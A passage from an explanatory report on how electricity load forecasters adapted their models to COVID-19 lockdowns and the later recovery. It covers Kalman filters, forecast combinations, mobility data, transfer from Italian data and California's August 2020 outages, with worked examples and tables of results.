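2. Gain K = P × x / (P × x² + σ²)
3. New θ = θ + K × (actual load − forecast)
4. New P = P − K × x × P + Q

The gain decides how strongly the model reacts to a miss. Suppose x and σ² are both 1, and the correct θ suddenly falls from 60 to 50, in thousands of megawatts. The filter's reaction depends on P:

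P = 0.01: K = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.01, so θ moves from 60 to 59.9
P = 1: K = 1 / 2 = 0.5, so θ moves from 60 to 55

A confident filter closes 1% of the gap after one observation, while an uncertain one closes half. If Q is zero, the confident filter remains behind. Ignoring noise, the uncertain filter's gap shrinks from 10 to 5, then 3.3, then 2.5 over the first three observations, while the confident filter still has 77% of its gap left after 30.

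Obst and colleagues tried several settings. In the static one, Q is zero, so the filter assumes the multipliers never change and gives every past day equal weight. By mid-March 2020 the filter had processed about 3,000 days, so another month of data could hardly change its estimates.

In the dynamic setting, Q is above zero, so P never shrinks to zero and the filter keeps adjusting. The researchers chose Q by searching for the values that best explained the data before September 2019. In the one-multiplier example, with a Q of 0.01, the gain settles at about 0.095, and the filter closes half of any gap in a week. But the filter also reacts to noise, so a gain of that size raises the average squared error by about 5% when nothing is changing.

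The researchers combined each setting with a reset at the break. They used a much larger Q on March 16 only, which in the example would add 1 to P. This kept the estimates of the multipliers but made them much less certain, so the model adjusted quickly to the first lockdown days.

They also tried fine-tuning, which changes the coefficients inside the curves as well. It starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps, each reducing the squared error on the new data. If each step closed 2% of the remaining gap between an old coefficient and its best fit to the new data, 50 steps would close 64% of the original gap and 100 steps would close 87%. Stopping early keeps coefficients near their old values where the new data contains little information about them.

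The table gives the MAPE of the main methods:

| Method | Sept. 1 – March 15 | March 16 – April 15 | April 16 – June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Unadapted model, corrected by its recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Refitted with more weight on recent days | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Static filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Static filter with reset | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
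| Dynamic filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Dynamic filter with reset | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |

The static filter was almost useless in the first month, but with a reset, the same filter cut the error by more than two-fifths. The improvement came from letting the model change quickly, and three quite different ways of doing this ended up within 0.06 points of each other. The reset helped mainly at the start, improving the dynamic filter by 0.93 points in the first month and by 0.27 points afterwards, when the filter's ordinary drift had largely caught up.

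These methods could adapt to the lockdown only once they had data from it. On March 16 and 17, the dynamic filter with reset had an RMSE of 2,674 MW, only 11% below the unadapted model's 3,005 MW. It had little data to learn from, because each half-hour of the day has its own filter, which receives one new observation a day. Over the whole month, even the best single method had twice the model's normal error.

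The researchers tested the methods with recorded temperatures instead of forecast ones, so the errors would have been larger in live use. Because every method had the same temperatures, this affects the methods' ranking much less than the size of their errors.

Their other advantage was setting the date of the break by hand. They chose March 16, the day before the official lockdown began, because load had already changed. A forecaster following the news could have picked a similar date, but an automatic alarm as slow as Nikseresht's on PJM data would have gone off after most of the month in which the reset helped most.

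### How a bad forecast improved the combination

Forecasters don't have to choose one repair. Obst and colleagues also combined all their candidates into a weighted average:

combined forecast = p₁ × forecast 1 + p₂ × forecast 2 + …

After each observation, an algorithm raises the weights of models that would have improved the combined forecast and lowers the others. On its own, this gave an error of 3.01% in the first month, worse than the best single method. Nearly all the models overestimated load, and a weighted average of forecasts that are all too high is also too high.

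The researchers then ran the ordinary model as if every day were a Saturday and added its forecasts to the combination. These forecasts were very inaccurate on their own, with an error of 6.09%, but adding them cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, the best result for that month, because they were too low when the others were too high.

Suppose actual load is 50,000 MW, an adapted model forecasts 52,000 MW and the Saturday model 44,000 MW:

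0.75 × 52,000 + 0.25 × 44,000 = 50,000 MW

The Saturday model's error is three times as large as the adapted model's, but with a quarter of the weight it cancels the adapted model's error exactly. Once the adapted model has caught up, the Saturday model makes the combined forecast worse. If the adapted model now forecasts 50,200 MW, the same weights give 48,650 MW, which is 1,350 MW too low. The algorithm has to take the weight away from the Saturday model again, and it did so imperfectly. From mid-April, the combination's error was slightly higher with the Saturday model (1.49%) than without it (1.44%).

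The best result thus depended partly on human judgment, because someone had to notice that lockdown days resembled Saturdays and add the candidate. PJM's staff used the same kind of knowledge when they compared the lockdown to a snow day, but the algorithm could estimate from the data how much weight to give the Saturday comparison. The full combination removed about two-thirds of the error that the lockdown had added to the unadapted model.

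### A competition with daily deadlines

Researchers who test methods on past data can keep adjusting them until they work. A forecasting competition makes this harder, because entrants must submit each forecast before they see the outcome. Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues organised one for the engineering association IEEE, described in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022). Entrants forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed city 16 to 40 hours ahead, for January 18 to February 16, 2021. The organisers released the data in daily batches that spring.

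The competition drew 239 registrations, but only 20 teams finished. The organisers' benchmark copied the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday), and only nine teams beat it by a statistically clear margin. On the final leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the winners had an average absolute error of 10.84 MW, compared with 11.85 and 11.89 MW for the next two teams and 15.52 MW for the benchmark. The city's load averaged about 1,100 MW, so the winners' error was around 1% of load.

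The winners were two of the researchers behind the French study, both of whom worked at EDF. In de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, they applied the Kalman filter to four kinds of model. For the neural network, they froze all the layers except the last and let the filter adjust that one. The table shows the average absolute error in the test month, in megawatts:

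| Adaptation | Linear | Neural network | Additive | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| Static | 15.7 | 22.9 | 17.0 | 20.5 |
| Static with reset | 14.4 | 35.4 | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| Dynamic | 14.9 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| Dynamic with reset | 13.6 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 16.2 |
| Dynamic, fast | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Self-adjusting | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

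The static filter with a reset, which had done so well in France, was the worst choice in this test for three of the four models, probably because of timing. The French test ended 12 weeks after the reset, whereas this one began more than ten months after a reset on March 1, 2020. A static filter learns quickly at first, but its gain shrinks every day. By January 2021, it was giving the spring lockdown, the summer and the autumn equal weight and was slow to follow anything new. A reset suits a single jump to a new stable pattern, but behaviour kept changing after the first lockdown.

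The fast dynamic setting handled this better. It used a much larger Q, chosen with data from 2020, while the ordinary dynamic setting used a Q fitted to earlier years. A model whose learning speed is set using data from calm years will tend to learn too slowly in a crisis. But the fast setting had not been the best on data from before the competition, so faster learning isn't always better.

The self-adjusting version, called VIKING, estimates σ² and Q along with the multipliers and lets them drift too, to avoid choosing the speed in advance. After a series of large misses, it has to distinguish noisier load, to which the model should react less, from moving multipliers, to which it should react more. Its error was within 0.3 MW of the fast setting's for every model, and it needed no break date. But the researchers improved VIKING after the competition, so its figures don't come from live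 forecasts.

Adaptation mattered more than the type of model. The best single forecaster was the plain linear model with the fast filter, which cut its error by half, from 22.8 to 11.2 MW. It is hard to tell how much of that gain was due to the pandemic. The unadapted linear model already had an error of 19.9 MW in the two months before March 2020. The autoregressive model, which uses only past load, improved from 27.0 to 14.6 MW between the two winters without any adaptation, so the test month was probably easier to forecast.

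Other parts of the winning entry would have helped in any year. All the figures in the table include a correction based on the pattern of each model's errors over the last 24 available hours. This correction reduced the unadapted neural network's error by 57%. De Vilmarest and Goude also corrected the weather forecasts they received, which cut the average temperature error in 2020 from 3.0 to 1.7 °C.

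Combining the 28 versions in the table lowered the error to 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single version. During the competition the pair had 72 candidates to combine. As they added more, the error on their validation data first fell sharply and then slowly rose, so they kept only a selection.

They kept changing the procedure by hand. On February 1 they mixed in a copy of the organisers' benchmark, which made the forecasts worse, and removed it two days later. On February 8 they dropped the combination and used the single model that had done best in the previous week. Their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW if they had left the first version alone, and they wrote that they should have trusted the combination's robustness.

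The loss was only 3%, but it fits the earlier evidence that overrides help most when people have information that the model lacks. De Vilmarest and Goude mostly reacted to a few days of recent errors, which the algorithm was already using.

The third-place entry used another method to adapt faster. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, trained each of his models on several stretches of recent history, from 28 days to about three years, so that some versions followed recent behaviour and others drew on data from several winters. An algorithm then weighted the forecasts by their past performance. For February 1, the selection procedure chose five models: two with about three years of data, one with less than three months, one with seven months and an exponential-smoothing model. On the validation data, their combined forecast had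 an error about 10% lower than that of the best single model.

As in France, combining models helped because their errors offset each other. In the forecast for February 1, one of the five models tended to be too low and another too high. Ziel also tried neural networks and decision-tree methods, but they didn't improve the combination. He thinks this is because the main influences on load were close to linear.

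Ziel also accounted for holidays lowering load less during a lockdown, which Spanish forecasters had not anticipated at Easter and on May 1. He scaled the holiday effect by the difference in load between busy and quiet hours in the previous week. If a holiday normally lowers load by 150 MW when that difference is 200 MW, it would lower the forecast by only 90 MW when the difference is 120 MW.

The competition is good evidence that frequent updating helps. All the leading teams used load from recent days to retrain or update their models, and three of the top four combined many models. The competition is weaker evidence about which method is best. Farrokhabadi and colleagues could distinguish the winners from everyone else in one statistical test, but could not distinguish the second- to fifth-placed teams from one another. The competition also tested forecasts for only 30 days and one city.

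The competition didn't test how the methods would perform in the first days of a shock. Entrants had ten months of pandemic data to learn from, and Ziel started his own trials in June 2020, when the strongest effects of the shutdown seemed to have passed. The organisers say it is unclear whether the methods would cope with load changes from other events. They also doubt whether operators could justify the staff and computing costs of maintaining dozens of models for a small gain, though they think better resilience might justify them.

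### Networks that keep learning

A neural network that trains on each new observation may overwrite what it had learned about ordinary times, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning methods try to prevent this while still learning from new data.

In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the approaches on 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne, which had two lockdowns in 2020. Each model trained on the first three months of a group's data. The frozen versions then stopped learning, while the online versions made a small adjustment after every new reading. The continual learner, FSNet (Fast and Slow Network), also updated after every reading.

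The table shows the average absolute error, in kilowatt-hours, for one group when the models' only inputs were past load and the time. N-BEATS is a neural network designed for forecasting.

| Method | Before | First lockdown | Between | Second lockdown | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, frozen | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
| N-BEATS, online | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
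| Copy of last week | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 53.2 |

The frozen network had worked well for about two years after training. In the lockdown its error rose more than sevenfold, and copying the previous week's load would have been more accurate. The error of the online version of the same network only doubled. FSNet's error was 14% lower than the online version's in the first lockdown and 28% lower in the second.

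FSNet was the best method for 12 of the 13 groups. Prabowo and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up by 35% on average, but the figure falls to 29% if two groups are excluded. In those two, the runner-up was a frozen model whose error in the first lockdown was about ten times FSNet's. In the one group where FSNet wasn't best, a frozen linear model did best in four of the five periods, so continual learning isn't always necessary.

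For most groups, the best method's error was smaller during the lockdowns than before them. The researchers conclude that a model that keeps learning could forecast load more easily during lockdowns because load varied less. Part of the improvement may reflect lower consumption, since the errors are measured in kilowatt-hours, not percentages.

These results probably overstate what an operator would gain. Grid operators train their models on years of data, not three months, and much of their modelling already uses recent load. A single group of buildings can also empty almost overnight, while a whole region's load falls by 10 or 20%.

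A test on Portugal's national load is closer to an operator's situation. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of neural network trained on data from 2009 to 2018 and tested on 2020 without retraining. Each day the networks received the latest load data, covering at least the previous week, but the errors of two of them still grew considerably in spring. This supports the French finding that fresh inputs don't make up for outdated weights.

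The third network, a temporal convolutional network, lost much less accuracy. It had been the least accurate of the three in the 2019 test, with an error of 2.24%, compared with 2.00% for N-BEATS. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the old patterns less closely, so its accuracy fell less when they changed. They recommend this network to operators who don't want to monitor and retrain their models constantly. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the 2020 comparison included only one network of each kind.

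The French results suggest that operators may not need to choose a cruder model, with its larger error in ordinary years, to get a smaller error in a rare crisis. The dynamic filter was more accurate than the unadapted model both during the lockdown and in the six months before it, when its error was 1.26%, compared with 1.39% for the unadapted model.

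## Did data from other places and from people's movements help?

The repairs described so far needed data from the lockdown itself, and French forecasters had none on March 16. They could get information sooner by using data from a place that had locked down earlier, or by adding an input that tracks people's behaviour directly.

### Borrowing from Italy

Italy locked down on March 9, a week before load changed in France. Obst and colleagues used the Italian data to estimate how a lockdown changes a load model, then applied that change to their French one:

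1. They fitted an Italian model to data from 2015 to 2019, with nearly the same terms as the French model.
2. They fine-tuned it on Italian data from February 28 up to the latest available day.
3. They subtracted the old Italian coefficients from the new ones. The difference, δ, is the change that the lockdown made to the model.
4. They multiplied δ by ρ, the ratio of French to Italian load over a year.
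5. They added the result to the French model:

new French coefficients = old French coefficients + ρ × δ

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the Italian model's effect for Tuesdays by 4,000 MW, and France uses 1.5 times as much electricity as Italy. The French effect for Tuesdays then falls by 6,000 MW, before France has had a Tuesday in lockdown. The researchers did not change the seasonal coefficients, because seasonal patterns differ between countries and a model needs at least a year of data to learn them.

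| Method | March 16–17 (RMSE) | March 16 – April 15 (MAPE) | April 16 – June 7 (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted French model | 3,005 MW | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Dynamic filter with reset | 2,674 MW | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Italian changes only | 1,984 MW | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| French fine-tuning only | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian changes, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |

On the first two days, the Italian changes cut the unadapted model's error by a third. From mid-April, they nearly doubled it.

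Obst and colleagues explain that Italian load recovered faster than French load in the second month. The method kept taking its corrections from Italy and never learned from its errors in France. If the correction had only faded, the error would have returned to about 3.12%, so the later Italian changes must have added error of their own. One likely reason is that the Italian model was learning an upward trend. If Italian load rises by 3% a week, a model that learns this will forecast 51,500 MW for France after a week at 50,000 MW, even if French load is flat.

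Once the researchers also fine-tuned the model on French data, the head start from Italian data made almost no difference over the first month. Their weighted combination of forecasts still benefited from the Italian version, giving it a large weight at the start and reducing that weight as the local methods caught up.

The method also needs data from a country that reacts in a similar way. Italy suited France because daily load curves in both countries became more like a Saturday's. The Italian corrections would probably have fitted less well in Germany, where the weekly pattern barely changed. Italy was the first European country to lock down, so it had no neighbour's lockdown data to use.

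Forecasters can also use data from one region to help forecast another that locks down at the same time. In *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting*, Antoniadis, Gaucher and Goude (2021) made several forecasts, ranging from deliberately low to deliberately high, for France and each of its 12 mainland regions. In a lockdown the low forecasts become the accurate ones, and an algorithm shifts weight to them. One version uses the same weights everywhere, so each half-hour provides 13 observations of how far load has fallen instead of one. The researchers report that regional data improved the national forecast, but that the lockdown's effect differed between regions, which limits how useful one region's data is for forecasting another.

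They also gave their models an index of how strict the government's rules were. Such an index has the same weakness as the official lockdown dates, which were a poor guide to when load changed.

### Adding data on movement

Mobility data measure what people actually do, whatever the lockdown rules require. In 2020 Google published daily figures for visits to workplaces, shops, transit stations and other places, relative to a five-week period in January and early February. Apple published the number of requests for directions. Chen, Yang and Zhang added both datasets to the inputs of a neural network that forecast the next day's load from the weather, the calendar and past load. Nobody was forecasting mobility, so they used the current day's figures to predict the next day's load.

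They had only 11 weeks of mobility data to train on, from February 15 to April 30. To get more from it, they sorted 12 regions into four groups of similar size and trained each group together. The regions in a group shared the first three of the network's five layers, and each region had its own last two. The shared layers could learn how movement generally affects load, and the separate ones how strongly each region responds. Pooling also gave the network more varied data, because cities that had reopened provided examples of what happens when people start moving again, which cities still closed did not have.

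The table gives the MAPE for May 1–15, 2020.

| Network | Seattle | New York State | France | Average of 12 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2018–2019 | 15.0% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| Retrained on February 15 – April 30 | 7.6% | 15.6% | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Retrained, with mobility | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Retrained, with mobility and common layers | 2.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

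Retraining alone made the forecasts worse in seven of the 12 regions, because 11 weeks is very little data for a network of this size. Adding mobility data halved the average error, and training regions together cut it by another 42%. Without the common layers, the retrained networks did much better in the first test week than in the second, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, meaning that the networks had learned accidental details of the few weeks they trained on.

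These gains are large, but the starting point was very poor. Between mid-April and early June, the unadapted French additive model had an error of 3.12%, against 22.7% for the network used here to represent ordinary forecasting. Even the best network, at 4.1%, did worse than the additive model, although the additive model had the advantage of recorded temperatures. In New York, the operator's published forecasts had an error of 2.7% in April, about half the best network's 5.2% in May. The study shows that mobility data can greatly improve a weak model, but it gives much less evidence about what they would add to a good one.

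### Comparing mobility with prices and case counts

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, compared three possible inputs for New York City. They kept each ordinary model as it was and added a correction:

new forecast = ordinary forecast + linear function of yesterday's input

The correction's input was mobility, the electricity price or the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases. It was fitted to the model's errors during the pandemic, which takes very little data. If a model forecasts 400 MW too much when mobility is 40% below normal, the correction is 10 MW per percentage point. When mobility recovers to 25% below normal, the correction automatically shrinks to 250 MW. A simple lockdown flag would keep subtracting 400 MW until someone changed it.

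The table gives the MAPE for March 21 to June 30, 2020, except in the first row, which covers January 1 to March 21.

| Version | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before lockdown | 3.10% | 2.84% | 4.54% |
| Original model | 8.63% | 8.20% | 10.79% |
| Updated with new data | 8.73% | 8.20% | 10.69% |
| With price | 6.22% | 6.58% | 7.27% |
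| With case counts | 7.34% | 8.93% | 6.88% |
| With mobility | 5.25% | 6.15% | 6.84% |

Mobility data was the best input for all three models and cut their errors by 25 to 39%. Case counts were less reliable and made the random forest worse. They measure the epidemic, and can double while people who are already at home stay there.

Electricity prices don't measure where people are, yet adding them cut the error by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Part of each gain may therefore have come from lowering forecasts that were too high, and almost any series that changed in March could have helped with that. A correction based on the model's own recent errors would have tested this, but the comparison didn't include one. The "updated" models are a weak substitute because the new data hardly changed them.

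Wang and Wang got a less favourable result for New York State in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021). They tested three neural networks, including two designed for sequences (an LSTM and a GRU), on the ten weeks after the stay-at-home order of March 22, 2020. They trained the networks on the usual data, and also tried training them only on weekends from before the order, on the theory that a lockdown day resembles a weekend. In further tests they added each lockdown week to the training data once it was over.

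| Training data and extra input | Fully connected | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days before the order, weather | 4.48% | 5.32% | 4.85% |
| Weekends before the order, weather | 4.04% | 3.85% | 4.13% |
| Weekends and past lockdown weeks, weather | 4.08% | 4.26% | 4.04% |
| Weekends and past lockdown weeks, mobility | 4.84% | 5.21% | 5.26% |
| Weekends and past lockdown weeks, case counts | 7.15% | 5.38% | 8.05% |

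Wang and Wang conclude that mobility data helped slightly, but they compare every network with the LSTM's original result of 5.32%. Two of the three networks did worse with mobility data than in their own original tests. However, mobility data seems to have replaced weather data in these tests instead of being added to it. If so, the tests show that mobility data is a poor substitute for weather data, which is unsurprising, but not whether using both would improve the forecasts.

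The weekend result is more useful because every operator already has weekend data on the first day of a lockdown. Mobility and case data were no use in the first week because, as with Itron's lockdown variable, a model can learn their effect on load only from lockdown data, and the networks had none yet.

In Melbourne, too, learning from new data helped more than adding pedestrian counts. Prabowo and colleagues added data from 42 pedestrian counters to their forecasts for 13 groups of buildings. For the group described earlier, the counts reduced the frozen N-BEATS network's error in the first lockdown by 13%. Letting the same network learn from each new reading, without the counts, reduced it by 82%. Pedestrian counts improved the best forecasts for only five of the 13 groups, usually by 3 to 23%. Adding dozens of inputs also made overfitting more likely.

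### Could operators have relied on these inputs?

Many studies found that mobility and load fell together. Nathan Doumèche's thesis, *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), cites strong correlations in the United States, Ireland and France. But an operator can only use mobility data to forecast load if the data arrive before the forecast is due and the correlation lasts.

Mobility data are often available in close to real time, according to Chen, Yang and Zhang, but better data can take longer. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* used records from the mobile operator Orange to build an index that estimated how many people were travelling to work across France. In the energy crisis of winter 2022–23, adding this index lowered the error of the best combined forecast from 1.8% to 1.6%. The researchers ran the test as if the index arrived without delay, but they expected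 that cleaning and adjusting the data would take a few days in practice. They had not measured how much of the gain would remain with that delay.

The index also reduced error less than adaptation did. It lowered the ordinary additive model's error from 3.5% to 3.3%, while a dynamic Kalman filter without the index lowered it to 1.9%.

Operators would also depend on whoever supplies the data. Google stopped updating its mobility reports in mid-October 2022, just as French demand was falling sharply again. Orange's indices are not openly available.

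There is some evidence that the relation lasts. In the French data from July 2019 to March 2022, load followed the work index the same way on holidays as on ordinary days. But those data leave out March to June of every year, so they miss the first lockdown and reopening. Chen, Yang and Zhang used their network to project that Seattle's peak load in January 2021 would be over 300 MW lower if mobility stayed at its spring level. This assumes that a relation learned between February and April also holds in midwinter, and they had no later data to check it against.

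NYISO warned that behavioural inputs can conflict with the economic indicators that some load models already use. Suppose load is 1,000 MW below normal, workplace visits are down 50% and employment is down 10%. A model could fit the drop equally well using visits alone, at 20 MW per percentage point, or employment alone, at 100 MW per point. If visits then recover to 20% below normal but employment doesn't change, the first version would predict load 400 MW below normal and the second 1,000 MW below.

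## What happened when demand recovered and when later shocks came?

California's forecasts recovered before its demand did. *The Grid Under Extremes* (Bergman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that the state's week-ahead forecasts were systematically too high for five consecutive weeks, from March 16 to April 19, 2020, mostly between 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. The bias then disappeared, although CAISO still recorded clear load reductions in the morning and at midday in May. The forecasts had adjusted to lockdown demand, so a return to normal demand would produce new errors.

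### Recovery as a second shift

In the earlier toy example, a French-style model learned during a lockdown to predict Monday's load by multiplying Sunday's by about 1.09 instead of the usual 1.25. Suppose offices then reopen, and load rises from 48,000 MW on Sunday to 60,000 MW on Monday. The model forecasts about 52,200 MW for Monday, 7,800 MW too low. It fails for the same reason as in March, but a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

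J.T. Smith of MISO had raised this concern in April 2020, when he asked whether forecasting too little load during the recovery would create reliability risks. Tomich pointed out that a reopening in late spring or summer would coincide with the start of the air-conditioning season, so demand would rise for two reasons at once. Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, expected demand to recover more slowly than it had fallen.

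When corrections lag, forecast errors are smaller if demand recovers slowly. In the earlier MISO example, load fell by 700 MW a day, and corrections that ran two days behind left the forecast 1,400 MW too high. If load falls at that rate for ten days and then takes 100 days to recover, it rises by only 70 MW a day, and the same lag leaves the forecast 140 MW too low.

The daily errors add up to the same total in both directions because the smaller ones last ten times as long, but reserves can absorb an error of 140 MW far more easily than one of 1,400 MW.

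PJM's demand returned slowly. Its daily peaks were 12 to 14% below normal in the first half of May 2020, and PJM's *Recent COVID-19 Load Impacts* (2021) put the weekday reduction at about 1% since the start of 2021. Recovery was uneven, however, and a local correction could stop working much sooner. The corrections that French researchers had borrowed from Italy became inaccurate within two months because Italy recovered first.

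Operators in the Northeast did not expect spring's low demand to last into summer. NYISO reported that overall electricity use had dropped by 8 to 10%, but it kept its projection of the summer peak, partly because it expected load to rise as the state reopened, according to Daily Energy Insider's *New York region has plenty of capacity to handle summer energy load*. If NYISO had cut the projection by 8%, a normal peak would have exceeded it by almost 9%. In New England, demand from June 1 to July 11 was consistent with the operator's long-range forecast for 2020, according to RTO Insider's *ISO-NE*, although spring load had been 3 to 5% below the backcast.

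Total electricity use could be normal even when homes used more than usual and businesses used less. In five San Francisco Bay Area counties, Bergman and colleagues found that home use stayed at or above its expected level while other use stayed below it. The difference mattered most in hot weather.

### Corrections that failed in the heat

During an unusually warm week in California, from May 4 to 10, CAISO found that load was still down in the morning and at midday, but the reduction in the evening peak had almost vanished. It saw the same pattern on warm days through late June. In July, average load ranged from 3.5% below the expected level to 2.0% above it, depending on the hour, with the largest reductions between 6 a.m. and noon.

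A likely reason is that people at home were cooling houses that would otherwise have stood empty, while many workplaces kept their own cooling on. Load would then start from a lower level but rise faster with temperature. In an invented example, d is the number of degrees above the point where people start using air conditioning:

Normal load = 26,000 + 900 × d
Lockdown load = 24,500 + 1,050 × d

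On a mild day, when d is 0, the lockdown lowers load by 1,500 MW, or 5.8%. When d is 10 degrees, the two formulas give the same load. When d is 15 degrees, lockdown load is 40,250 MW, 750 MW above normal. A forecaster who still cuts the normal forecast by 5.8% will predict about 37,200 MW, roughly 3,000 MW too low. The unadjusted forecast would be too low by 750 MW, about a quarter of that error.

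An adaptive model can make a similar mistake. After several mild weeks, it may have learned the lower starting level but not the steeper response to heat, which shows up only on hot days. It would then forecast 24,500 + 900 × 15 = 38,000 MW, which is 2,250 MW too low. Forecasters could not detect this problem from the model's accuracy during the mild weeks.

Operators therefore needed a way to end corrections without relying on a calendar date. For Spain, López and colleagues propose an add-on that changes the existing model's output only while the model is "out of control", and report that it reduces errors in those periods. The correction ends when the model's errors return to their usual range.

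A rule for switching off a correction has to be based on the original model's error. Suppose the original forecast is 5,000 MW too high and the correction removes the whole error. A rule based on the corrected forecast would switch the correction off, and the next forecast would be 5,000 MW too high again. Operators avoid this by continuing to run the uncorrected model in the background.

### California's outages in August 2020

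On August 14 and 15, 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, CAISO ordered rotating power cuts for the first time since 2001. The cuts affected about 492,000 customers on the first day and 321,000 on the second. The official evidence gives little support to the possibility that models trained on lockdown demand caused the shortage by forecasting too little load.

The table shows CAISO's day-ahead forecast of each day's peak demand. The figures come from the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), which CAISO wrote with two state agencies. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

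| Date | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Error (% of actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | 46,257 | 46,797 | −540 | −1.2 |
| August 15 | 45,514 | 44,947 | +567 | +1.3 |
| August 16 | 44,395 | 43,815 | +580 | +1.3 |
| August 17 | 49,825 | 45,152 | +4,673 | +10.3 |
| August 18 | 50,485 | 47,118 | +3,367 | +7.1 |
| August 19 | 47,382 | 46,023 | +1,359 | +3.0 |

The figures for August 14 are inconsistent. Elsewhere the same analysis gives a shortfall of 825 MW, and the *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent market monitor, gives about 1,000 MW. Even the largest figure is 2.1% of load, well below CAISO's average error in April.

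The error is also too small to suggest that a large spring correction was still in place. CAISO's weekday reductions since March had averaged up to 5.0% at peak hours. Cutting a forecast of 46,257 MW by that much would have lowered it to about 43,900 MW, which would have been 2,900 MW too low.

The power cuts came after the daily peak, in the early evening, when solar output was fading and demand was still high. At the most critical moment, CAISO's forecast was above actual load by 511 MW on August 14 and 632 MW on August 15. But operators had already called on 800 to 900 MW of emergency demand response, under which customers cut their use on request. Without it, load might have been slightly above the forecast on both days.

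The companies that buy power for their customers made a much larger error. Their day-ahead bids were 3,386 MW below the actual peak on August 14 and 3,434 MW below it on August 15, or 7 to 8% of load. The day-ahead market therefore appeared to have power to spare and scheduled exports to other states. CAISO's later reliability check should have revealed the problem, but an earlier software change hid it. CAISO removed that change from the check in September.

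Buyers whose models had learned lockdown demand would have erred in this direction too. The final analysis, which CPUC (2021), the state's utilities regulator, announced in January, points to other causes. Golding (2021), in *Reply Testimony of Samuel Golding*, quotes its findings:

- Local public agencies that buy power for residents forecast less accurately than the big utilities, and had trouble getting timely and reliable meter data.
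- The utilities forecast load for their whole territory and then separated out the customers they still served. They told CAISO that changes in that customer base had made this harder.

Golding was testifying for a consumer group that wanted faster access to meter data, so he had an interest in making the first point. It is still plausible, because a model can't adapt to a change in load until it receives data that reflects it. A system operator measures total load continuously, which gives it a large advantage over a buyer that waits days or weeks for its customers' readings. Texas requires its utilities to share 15-minute readings the next day.

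In January 2019, the California Energy Commission adopted the forecast that determined how much generating capacity the state lined up for August 2020, so low demand in spring 2020 could not have lowered it. CAISO attributes the August blackouts mainly to extreme heat, planning targets that no longer matched early-evening needs, and market practices. It notes that planners had not anticipated the pandemic's changes in demand, but does not list those changes among the main causes. The market monitor agreed that there was no single cause, and added the sudden loss of several large gas plants.

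The largest forecast errors came after the power cuts, on August 17 and 18, partly because the forecasts had prompted successful efforts to reduce demand. The governor's office and state agencies asked residents to save power, and arranged for factories, ships and oil producers to draw less from the grid. CAISO estimated that these efforts lowered the peaks by nearly 4,000 MW.

### Lockdown data in later training sets

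A model trained on those two days without further information would learn to expect a load of only about 45,000 MW on a very hot Monday in August. In the next heat wave, it would forecast too little load unless people again made an exceptional effort to save electricity. Forecasters can flag such days, or add the estimated savings back to the recorded load before training.

Lockdown data pose the same problem on a larger scale. In an invented example, April load averaged 60,000 MW in both 2018 and 2019 and 50,000 MW in 2020. A simple model predicts April 2021 load by averaging the three years. Load might return to 60,000 MW or settle at 58,500 MW because some people keep working from home.

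| Treatment of April 2020 | Forecast (MW) | Error if load is 60,000 MW | Error if load is 58,500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it at full weight | 56,667 | −3,333 | −1,833 |
| Give it a quarter of the weight | 58,889 | −1,111 | +389 |
| Drop it | 60,000 | 0 | +1,500 |
| Flag it as a lockdown, then switch the flag off | 60,000 | 0 | +1,500 |

Leaving the lockdown data untreated is the worst choice in both cases. Dropping it works if behaviour returns to normal, but leaves the model with no record of how people at home respond to heat. Flagging the data preserves that record and lets the forecaster set the flag anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.15 would give the correct 58,500 MW, but the forecaster has to judge what value to use. Giving the data a lower weight avoids that judgement, but it blends two kinds of behaviour and may describe neither.

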